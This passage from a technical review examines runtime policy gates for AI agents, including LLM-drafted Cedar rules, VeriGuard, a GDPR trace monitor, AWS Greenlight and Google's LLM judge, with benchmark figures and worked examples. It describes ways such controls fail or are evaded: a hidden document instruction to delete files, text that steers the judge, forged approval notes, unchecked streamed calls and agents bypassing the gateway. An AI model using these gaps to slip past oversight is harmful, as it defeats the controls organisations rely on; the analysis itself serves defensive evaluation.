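| A condition that the dose be above 1,000 and below 500 | Vacuous rules |
| A second rule that forbids every order | Conflicts |
| A limit of 10,000 instead of 1,000 | Only the language model |

Only the language model compares the limit with the English sentence, and it can misread that sentence just as the first model did.

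The published result has 39 forbid rules. The pipeline derived 19 from the policy, and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the other 20 from the code for Hong and colleagues' checks, because Mondl and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with those checks.

The only permit rule also permits everything. This switches off Cedar's default denial, so any action that no rule forbids goes through. Many of the forbid rules apply only if a certain field is present, so they block nothing if the program that supplies the history leaves the field out. One rule on user confirmation is safer because it blocks the request if the field is missing. Mondl and colleagues say their system blocks actions when something fails, which may be true when the policy engine crashes but isn't true of a missing field.

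### What the generated rules blocked

Mondl and colleagues claim that their rules cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 hand-written checks, but they don't report how many requirements the rules cover. They compare the 23 checks with all 88 requirements, although Hong and colleagues considered only 34 of those enforceable. As evidence of better coverage, they replayed recorded runs through Cedar and counted how many runs contained at least one call that it would have blocked:

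| Tasks and tools | Runs that broke one of the 23 rules | Runs blocked by Cedar | Runs with a write attempt blocked by Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, general tools | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary, typed tools | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary, typed tools with checks | 0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial, general tools | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial, typed tools | 62.0% | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
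| Adversarial, typed tools with checks | 0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

With the general tools, Cedar's block rate is lower than the violation rate, although the paper describes it as consistently higher. The paper attributes the higher block rates to the generated rules covering more, but wrong blocks could explain them equally well.

Nobody measured how many of the blocks were wrong, but the number could be large. None of the 300 ordinary tasks prompts the agent to break a rule, yet Cedar blocked nearly every run in which the agent tried to write to a record. Many of these blocks may be correct, since the policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any write. Two rules test the same confirmation field, and the replays triggered each of them 416 times, while only 358 runs contained a write attempt. So a false value in that field may explain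 most of the blocked writes, either because the user hadn't confirmed or because the program didn't recognize the confirmation.

The rules also blocked many runs that only read data. With typed tools, Cedar blocked 173 ordinary runs, including 94 of the 216 that only read records. The other 79 contained a write attempt. These figures contradict Mondl and colleagues' statement that Cedar can't block a run without a write attempt. Some of the rules apply to reading, such as one that forbids requests for more than 50 entries and another that forbids any tool call after an error.

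As Ray's example of agents A and B showed, recorded runs can't show how an agent would react to a new gate. In live use, this agent could have asked the user to confirm after a block. But the rule about errors might make recovery impossible, because it blocks every tool call while the field `last_tool_error` is true. If only a successful call can clear that field, a single error ends the agent's work for the session.

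### Valid, consistent and wrong

In medicine, "stat" means "immediately". The policy says that the agent may mark an order as stat only if the user has asked for urgency, and one of the generated rules enforces this. Another rule, from the 20 that Claude transcribed, forbids any test order whose priority is something other than stat. Suppose a doctor asks for a routine blood test and says nothing about urgency:

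| Priority in the agent's order | "Only stat" rule | Urgency rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Blocks | Allows | Blocked |
| Stat | Allows | Blocks | Blocked |
| None | Allows | Allows | Allowed |

The agent can't mark a routine test as routine. Both rules have correct syntax and fit the schema. They are also logically consistent, since an order without a priority satisfies both, as does a stat order that the user described as urgent, but the combination is absurd. According to the comment beside the "only stat" rule, that rule reflects the shape of the benchmark's test data and doesn't follow from the policy. The replays triggered it 280 times.

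Some other rules are too strict in less obvious ways. The policy lets a user backdate an entry by explicit instruction, but a transcribed rule rejects any measurement timed more than an hour from the present. If a nurse records yesterday's blood pressure under yesterday's date, the gate blocks the entry even if a doctor asked for it. Another rule treats a measurement as a duplicate if the same type and value already appear in the session, so a patient whose pulse is 72 twice in an afternoon would have only one reading on record.

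Rules can also be too loose when the programs that supply their facts misread the input. The urgency rule relies on a program that searches the user's messages for words such as "rush" and "hurry". If a user writes "no rush", the program would probably treat it as a request for urgency, and the agent could then mark the order as stat.

A doctor looking at the three orders in the table would notice the problem at once, without reading any Cedar. So showing experts the decisions that rules produce is a better way to find such errors than asking them to read the rules. The useful cases are those close to a boundary, such as the same order with and without a request for urgency.

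### VeriGuard and GuardAgent on hospital access control

Comparing the generated rules' decisions with labeled answers directly measures the quality of a translation. The EICU-AC benchmark does this for an agent that uses ten databases to answer questions about intensive-care patients. Each user has a role that gives access to only certain databases and certain kinds of information in them. The agent must refuse a question if the answer requires anything else.

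*GuardAgent* (2024) presents a second agent that guards the first. It plans a check with the help of stored examples, writes guard code and runs it. Nothing proves the code correct. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof. From the same written request, a language model produces a Python function that allows or denies an action and, separately, the constraints that the function must satisfy. The system also lists ambiguities in the request for the user to resolve, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. After automatic tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

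{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the preconditions hold before the function p runs, the postconditions hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises the code or the constraints.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on EICU-AC and on Mind2Web-SC, where the rules forbid certain users to do certain things on websites. They took GuardAgent's figures from its own paper. All numbers are percentages:

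| System | Hospital: correct decisions | Hospital: forbidden requests denied | Web: correct decisions | Web: forbidden requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent, GPT-4 | 98.7 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| VeriGuard, GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 95.1 | 99.0 |
| VeriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 97.2 | 99.0 |

The benchmark supplies the right answers, so the hospital result isn't circular. But access by role is among the easiest policies to translate, since it amounts to a table of who may see what. GuardAgent also did well there, with more than 98 percent accuracy on each of the four models tested, and it never refused a permitted request in the GPT-4 test. On the web tasks, VeriGuard with GPT-4o let through 1 percent of the forbidden actions, and about 9 percent of its denials were wrong.

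Such errors can survive a proof in two ways. First, the same model writes the function and the constraints, so it can make the same mistake in both, a risk that also affects MANTRA's tests. If it misreads the policy as letting nurses see billing data, the function will allow this, the constraints will require it, and Nagini will prove that they agree. Miculicich and colleagues therefore say that the user has to check the constraints. Second, a language model extracts the facts that the function needs at run time, such as the user's role, from the agent's text. If it mistakes a nurse for a physician, the proven function will give the nurse a physician's rights.

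The published results also don't show how much the proof adds. On Agent Security Bench, VeriGuard's generated code, clarifications and tests cut the share of attacks that succeeded from about half to zero before the proof step. An LLM judge with the same information also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed 40 percent of tasks, compared with 63 percent with VeriGuard (both using Gemini 2.5 Flash). The proof may still catch rare errors that the benchmark doesn't contain.

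### Privacy law as formulas

A hospital also has to translate rules that it didn't write. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, express four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as conditions on a trace. Their monitor, C-Trace, labels each event with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves. With eᵢ for the event at position i, the conditions are roughly:

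| Principle | Condition on the trace |
|---|---|
| Consent | If eᵢ uses personal data for purpose π, the person consented to π at some earlier point, unless π needs no consent |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose of eᵢ is on the organization's declared list |
| Data minimization | Every kind of data in a tool call is necessary for at least one of its purposes |
| Erasure | If eᵢ erases a person's data, no later event discloses that person's data |

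The erasure rule looks into the future, but a monitor can only look back. Kahani and colleagues therefore rewrite it as a description of the violation:

mentions(s) ∧ ONCE erasure(s)

where ONCE means "at some earlier point". The monitor blocks an event that mentions person s if s has already had their data erased.

All four conditions are safety properties, so C-Trace can enforce them by blocking events. Suppose a patient has agreed to treatment, and a user tells the agent, "She agreed to the research study yesterday, so send them her file." C-Trace doesn't count this sentence as consent, because only the application's own consent form or register can add a consent event to the trace. The monitor finds no consent event for research and blocks the call.

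Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on a shop, an airline, a bank and a medical agent modeled on MedAgentBench, with 400 attack conversations for each. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and had instructions not to refuse anything, so that the results would reflect the monitor alone. In the medical case, the attacks had these results:

| Attack | Succeeded without a monitor | Missed with exact labels | Missed with 10% of labels lost | Missed with 50% of labels lost |
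|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use without consent | 50% | 0% | 10% | 42% |
| Undeclared purpose | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unnecessary data | 85% | 0% | 2% | 34% |
| Disclosure after erasure | 40% | 0% | 12% | 48% |

The last three columns count only attacks that would have succeeded without the monitor. The rule on purposes is unaffected because the experiment removed only labels for kinds of data. Across all four agents, the monitor let through at most 12 percent of the attacks of any type when 10 percent of the labels were missing. When the researchers instead added wrong labels at the same rate, the monitor blocked up to 16 percent of harmless conversations, compared with none when the labels were exact.

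The labels come from a program that searches text for personal data, so C-Trace has the same weakness as FORGE's keyword searches. Real errors may also be worse than the random ones in this test, because an attacker can choose wording that the search misses.

It is also unclear whether the formulas express the law. Kahani and colleagues wrote them in two other formal languages, and all the versions gave the same verdicts on hundreds of traces. Like the agreement between the monitors that Kekatos and colleagues compared, this tests the code and not the formulas. A more informative comparison used a language model that had only the text of the regulation. It agreed with the scoring program on 99 percent of the data-minimization violations and all of the erasure violations, but on only 71 percent of the consent violations. Kahani and colleagues attribute the gap to real ambiguity about when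 a purpose requires consent, which lawyers would have to resolve before anyone could call a formula faithful.

The erasure condition is clearer, but in a hospital it would be wrong as it stands. The GDPR has exceptions to the right to erasure, for instance when the law requires an organization to keep the data. Kahani and colleagues say a developer can add such exceptions, but the basic formula leaves them out, so a patient's request for deletion could stop the agent from showing a doctor a record that the hospital must keep.

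Kahani and colleagues left out HIPAA, the US health privacy law, because they wanted one set of rules to fit all four agents. The GDPR formulas would need changes to cover it. Like GDPR, HIPAA limits disclosures to the minimum necessary, but it generally exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment. A gate that applied the data-minimization condition in a US hospital could therefore withhold information that the law allows a treating doctor to see.

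## Two commercial services: AWS Greenlight and Google's semantic governance policies

Two commercial services, both still in preview, offer a gate to businesses that employ nobody who can write rules in logic. AWS Greenlight, announced in December 2026, uses a language model to turn company documents into formal rules before the agent starts work. With Google's semantic governance policies, announced a few weeks earlier, a business writes its rules in plain language, and a language model applies them to each call the agent proposes, without formal rules.

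### How Greenlight gets its rules

Greenlight builds on AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. Amazon announced a policy feature for AgentCore in December 2025, giving a ban on refunds above $1,000 as an example. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that a team can write such a rule in plain language, and the service converts it to Cedar. AgentCore Gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools, then checks every request against the rule. In August 2026, AWS added rules about sequences of actions, written in Dogwood (*Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*).

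With these features, customers still had to come up with the rules themselves. Greenlight drafts them. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes the process:

1. Greenlight denies the agent access to all tools and network destinations, and the team decides which ones to allow.
2. The team selects material such as procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.
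3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed change would block, then decides whether to approve it.
5. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to AgentCore Gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents.
6. Later, the team can supply records of what the agent has done, and Greenlight proposes changes for approval.

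The default denial is safer than the rule set Mondl and colleagues published, which permitted everything no rule forbade. But it applies to tools and destinations, so once a team has allowed the email tool, the agent can probably email anyone unless another rule restricts the recipients.

The preview in step 4 should catch rules that are much too strict. It would have shown a hospital that the "only stat" rule blocked hundreds of calls. It is less useful for rules that are too loose, because it can reveal a missing block only if the scenarios or logs contain a call that the rule should have stopped.

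The drafting model can also infer the wrong rules from the logs. According to ITWeb, Greenlight infers rules from an agent's earlier behavior to capture nuances that nobody wrote down. If the agent has been waiving a fee for months against company policy, the model may mistake the waiver for an unwritten rule, and only the person who approves the rule can notice the mistake.

Enforcement happens outside the agent, so the agent can't change the rules, but the rules apply only to traffic that passes through the enforcement point. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the rules on sequences can govern tool calls, calls to other agents and calls to models only if the agent makes them through the gateway. Brooker (2026) therefore recommends putting the agent in a box, with a policy layer at the gateway that controls its access to tools. Otherwise,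 an agent with a database password and an open network connection could bypass the gateway.

### What Garman promised and what Bice conceded

According to ITWeb, Garman claimed at Greenlight's launch that its logic rules out any misinterpretation and leaves an agent no way to break "a specified rule". *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Preethi C N, the AWS director responsible for AgentCore, similarly spoke of 100 percent enforcement instead of 99.9 percent. Bice was more careful, saying that the proof covers only what the customer has specified and modeled. He also called Greenlight just one tool in a set, according to Computertrends.

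The second half of Garman's claim is compatible with Bice's caveat if "a specified rule" means the formal rule, every call passes through the gate, and the gate has the right facts. The first half is not compatible with it, because a language model drafts the rule from prose and can misinterpret that prose.

Greenlight's results depend heavily on the specification. In InfoCom's interview *Shawn Bice, VP of AI Services AWS* (2026), Bice described an airline agent that can book, change and cancel tickets but must never leave a passenger stranded. Greenlight would search the possible combinations of tool calls and return either a sequence that breaks the rule or a proof that none exists.

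Before it can do so, someone has to define "stranded". If it means "without a booking", the search quickly finds a counterexample, in which the agent cancels the old ticket and then discovers that the new flight is full. One repair is to require a new booking before each cancellation:

∀c : cancel. ∃c′ : book. c′ ≺ c ∧ passenger(c′) = passenger(c)

This rule stops passengers from cancelling a trip they no longer want. It also allows a new booking for the wrong city. No rule for the agent can help when a storm grounds every flight, because the passenger is stranded without the agent making any tool call.

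Goldstuck reports that Garman's example at the launch was a family of four who must all end up on the same new flight. If the agent moves them one at a time, the gate may correctly allow three changes before the flight fills up. The gate can then stop the agent from putting the fourth passenger on another flight, but the family is still split. The airline needs a tool that moves all four in one step or not at all. Garman also said that the father would get an aisle seat. A gate can reject a booking without an aisle seat, but it can't guarantee that the plane has one left.

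Agreeing on the rules may take longer than formalizing them. According to Computertrends, Amazon announced that rules can be created in minutes or hours, but Bice declined to give a general estimate. Legal and finance departments may have contradictory requirements. Greenlight is supposed to reveal such conflicts, but people have to resolve them.

### Google's judge

Google's service puts an LLM judge at a checkpoint outside the agent. As Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* explains, the judge compares each proposed call with the company's written rules and with what the user asked for. The comparison with the user's request is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules. If a call fails either check, the service blocks it and replaces the model's whole response with a denial message. The service also logs the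 verdict and the judge's reasons.

In Google's example, a finance team's agent has tools for searching a shared drive, opening files, emailing people and deleting drafts. The team's only policy is that, until the company publishes its quarterly results, the agent may send them only to addresses at example.com, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge allows an email to the company's controller but denies one to an outside investor with a copy to a personal Gmail account. In a third case, the agent reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder called Forecasts. The judge denies the deletion because the user didn't ask for it and no policy allows it.

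This last case is an indirect prompt injection, which CaMeL counters by writing the plan before any model reads the document. Google's judge instead has to detect that the instruction to delete came from the document and not from the user. Its decision is based partly on the conversation, so if the conversation includes the hidden text, an attacker can use that text to give instructions to the judge as well as the agent.

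Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warned that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. She recommended trying the service in dry run mode before enforcing its verdicts, and using it alongside other controls. The judge also needs facts such as the earnings date, which belong in the agent's system instructions.

The service also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model delivers piece by piece as it produces them. Developers often use streaming so that users see an answer sooner. A tool call in a streamed response apparently reaches the agent unchecked. Complete mediation would then depend on the streaming setting, which looks unrelated to security.

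Google also offers exact controls. The same gateway checks an agent's identity, applies fixed access rules and blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order demands a $10,000 refund, and ordinary code enforces the refund limit. A judge makes more sense for the finance team's policy, because whether an email reveals quarterly results depends on its content.

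### Quarterly results under each service

Take the rule "results go only to company addresses before the release date". For a system like Greenlight, the formal version is

send(m) ∧ results(m) ∧ now < release ⇒ recipients(m) ⊆ company addresses

The rule can read the recipients from the email's fields, but it must include people who are copied. It must also compare the whole domain, because a test for addresses that end in "example.com" would accept an address at notexample.com. "Release date" must be specified as an exact time in a stated time zone, and the gate needs a trusted clock.

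The difficult part is results(m), since an email has no field that states whether it contains quarterly results. One substitute is to ask whether the agent has opened the results folder:

send(m) ∧ ◆read(results folder) ∧ now < release ⇒ recipients(m) ⊆ company addresses

AgentCore's temporal policies can take account of earlier events in a session, so a gate can check a rule of this form. It is a milder version of Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file. With Google's service, the team just writes the sentence and supplies the date. The judge column in the following table shows what one would expect from the design, since nobody has measured it on these cases:

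| Email before the release | Formal rule on the folder | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Results to the controller at example.com | Allows | Should allow |
| Results from the folder to an outside investor | Blocks | Should block |
| Figures that the user typed into the chat, to an investor | Allows if the agent hasn't opened the folder | Should block |
| A lunch invitation to a supplier, after the agent opened the folder | Blocks | Should allow |
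| Results to an investor, with a forged note that the release has already happened | Blocks | May allow |
| Results to a company mailing list with outside members | Allows | Probably allows |

The judge does better than the formal rule when the content matters, but worse when somebody is lying. In Ray's experiment, a false claim of approval made most judges miss more violations, which suggests that the forged note is a real danger. Both fail on the mailing list because neither has the list of members. A program could look up the members, but someone would have to anticipate the need and require it.

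Now suppose the company's document contains only the sentence "Keep sensitive financial information inside the company until it is public." Greenlight's drafting model has to define "sensitive" and may limit it to files in the results folder. The people who approve the rule can see that definition and correct it. If they don't, the rule will never protect a sales forecast in another folder. Google's judge evaluates each email separately. It may classify the forecast as sensitive even though the document doesn't mention forecasts, but it may also allow an email that it blocked the day before.

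These errors need different kinds of testing. An attacker can reliably reuse a gap in a formal rule, but a tester who finds the gap can close it and confirm that it stays closed. A judge's error may not recur when a tester tries to reproduce it, yet an attacker may succeed by trying again.

A company could also combine the two methods. A formal rule would allow email to company addresses, and until the earnings release a judge would check only messages to outside addresses. The judge's mistakes then couldn't delay internal mail, but they could still let the results leak. For the week before the release, the company might therefore be wiser to have a person approve all outside email from this agent.

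### Google's verifier for access rules

Google also uses automated reasoning to check rules that are already written as formulas, in its Common Expression Language (CEL). Google and other cloud systems use CEL for access and security rules. In August 2026, Google released a verification framework for CEL because AI agents increasingly write and rewrite these rules. The framework uses Z3 to check a rule over all possible inputs instead of a set of test cases, according to Digital Magazin's *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen*.

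In one example, a policy should allow only ports 80 and 443 in production, the environment that serves real users. (A port is a number that directs network traffic to a particular program.) The original rule is

`(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)`

and an agent tidies it up to

`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

The new version looks equivalent, but CEL evaluates "and" (`&&`) before "or" (`||`), so the condition `is_prod` now applies only to port 80. To compare the rules, the verifier can ask Z3 for any values that satisfy

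old(is_prod, port) ≠ new(is_prod, port)

There are few cases to consider:

| Port | In production? | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| 80 | No | Blocks | Blocks |
| 443 | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| 443 | No | Blocks | Allows |
| Any other | Either | Blocks | Blocks |

The rules differ only for port 443 outside production, and the verifier reports a violation with these values. After the brackets are corrected to `is_prod && (port == 80 || port == 443)`, no values violate the rule and the result is "Verified".

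This proves that the new rule matches the old one, but not that either rule matches the English instruction. "Allow only ports 80 and 443 in production" could also mean that other environments have no restriction. On that reading, the original rule is wrong to block port 443 outside production, and the verifier would reject a new rule that corrected the error.

The framework can also test assumptions. For example, if an engineer believes that every request uses either a port above 1024 or one no higher than 80, Z3 returns port 81 as a counterexample, one of 944 ports in the gap. For larger policies, a developer specifies a condition to assume and a result to assert. In one check, the developer assumes that a program with special privileges has no approval and that the requester isn't an administrator, and asserts that the policy refuses to run the program. The verifier finds that a faulty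 policy lets the program into production anyway.

AWS's *Prove It, Part 1* sums up the appeal of such methods with the sentence "The proof either exists or it does not", but a verifier may not be able to determine which. Google's verifier has a third verdict, "Inconclusive", for rules that depend on functions it can't fully analyze. It also limits how deeply it searches nested data, to limit computation.

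The framework can't verify the finance team's policy when it is written as a plain-language sentence, because Z3 works only on formulas. It could verify a CEL rule about recipients and dates, which would be useful whenever an agent rewrites that rule.

### Previews, plans and missing tests

Greenlight and the two Google services are new, but Greenlight relies partly on AgentCore's policy feature, which has been generally available since March 2026. Turning a company's documents and logs into the right rules is newer and less proven.

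Millward writes that several consultancies and software companies have already started using Greenlight, but the one he interviewed, Presidio, said it had been "experimenting". Delta is "actively working on this", in Garman's words, and plans to check its agents' compliance with airline policies. ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight* notes that AWS has published no prices and that support for multi-agent systems is still to come. AWS nonetheless claimed, in a post quoted by TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, that agents with Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

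No independent test of Greenlight or Google's judge seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A test of any gate should report its coverage and error rates. A test of Google's judge would also have to measure how consistent its verdicts are on repeated calls and how much they change in response to text written to deceive it.

LoanLogics, which sells mortgage audit technology, could provide a demanding test of Greenlight. It wants to use the service to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. If human auditors have already decided enough of the same cases, the company could compare their decisions with the results of the generated rules.
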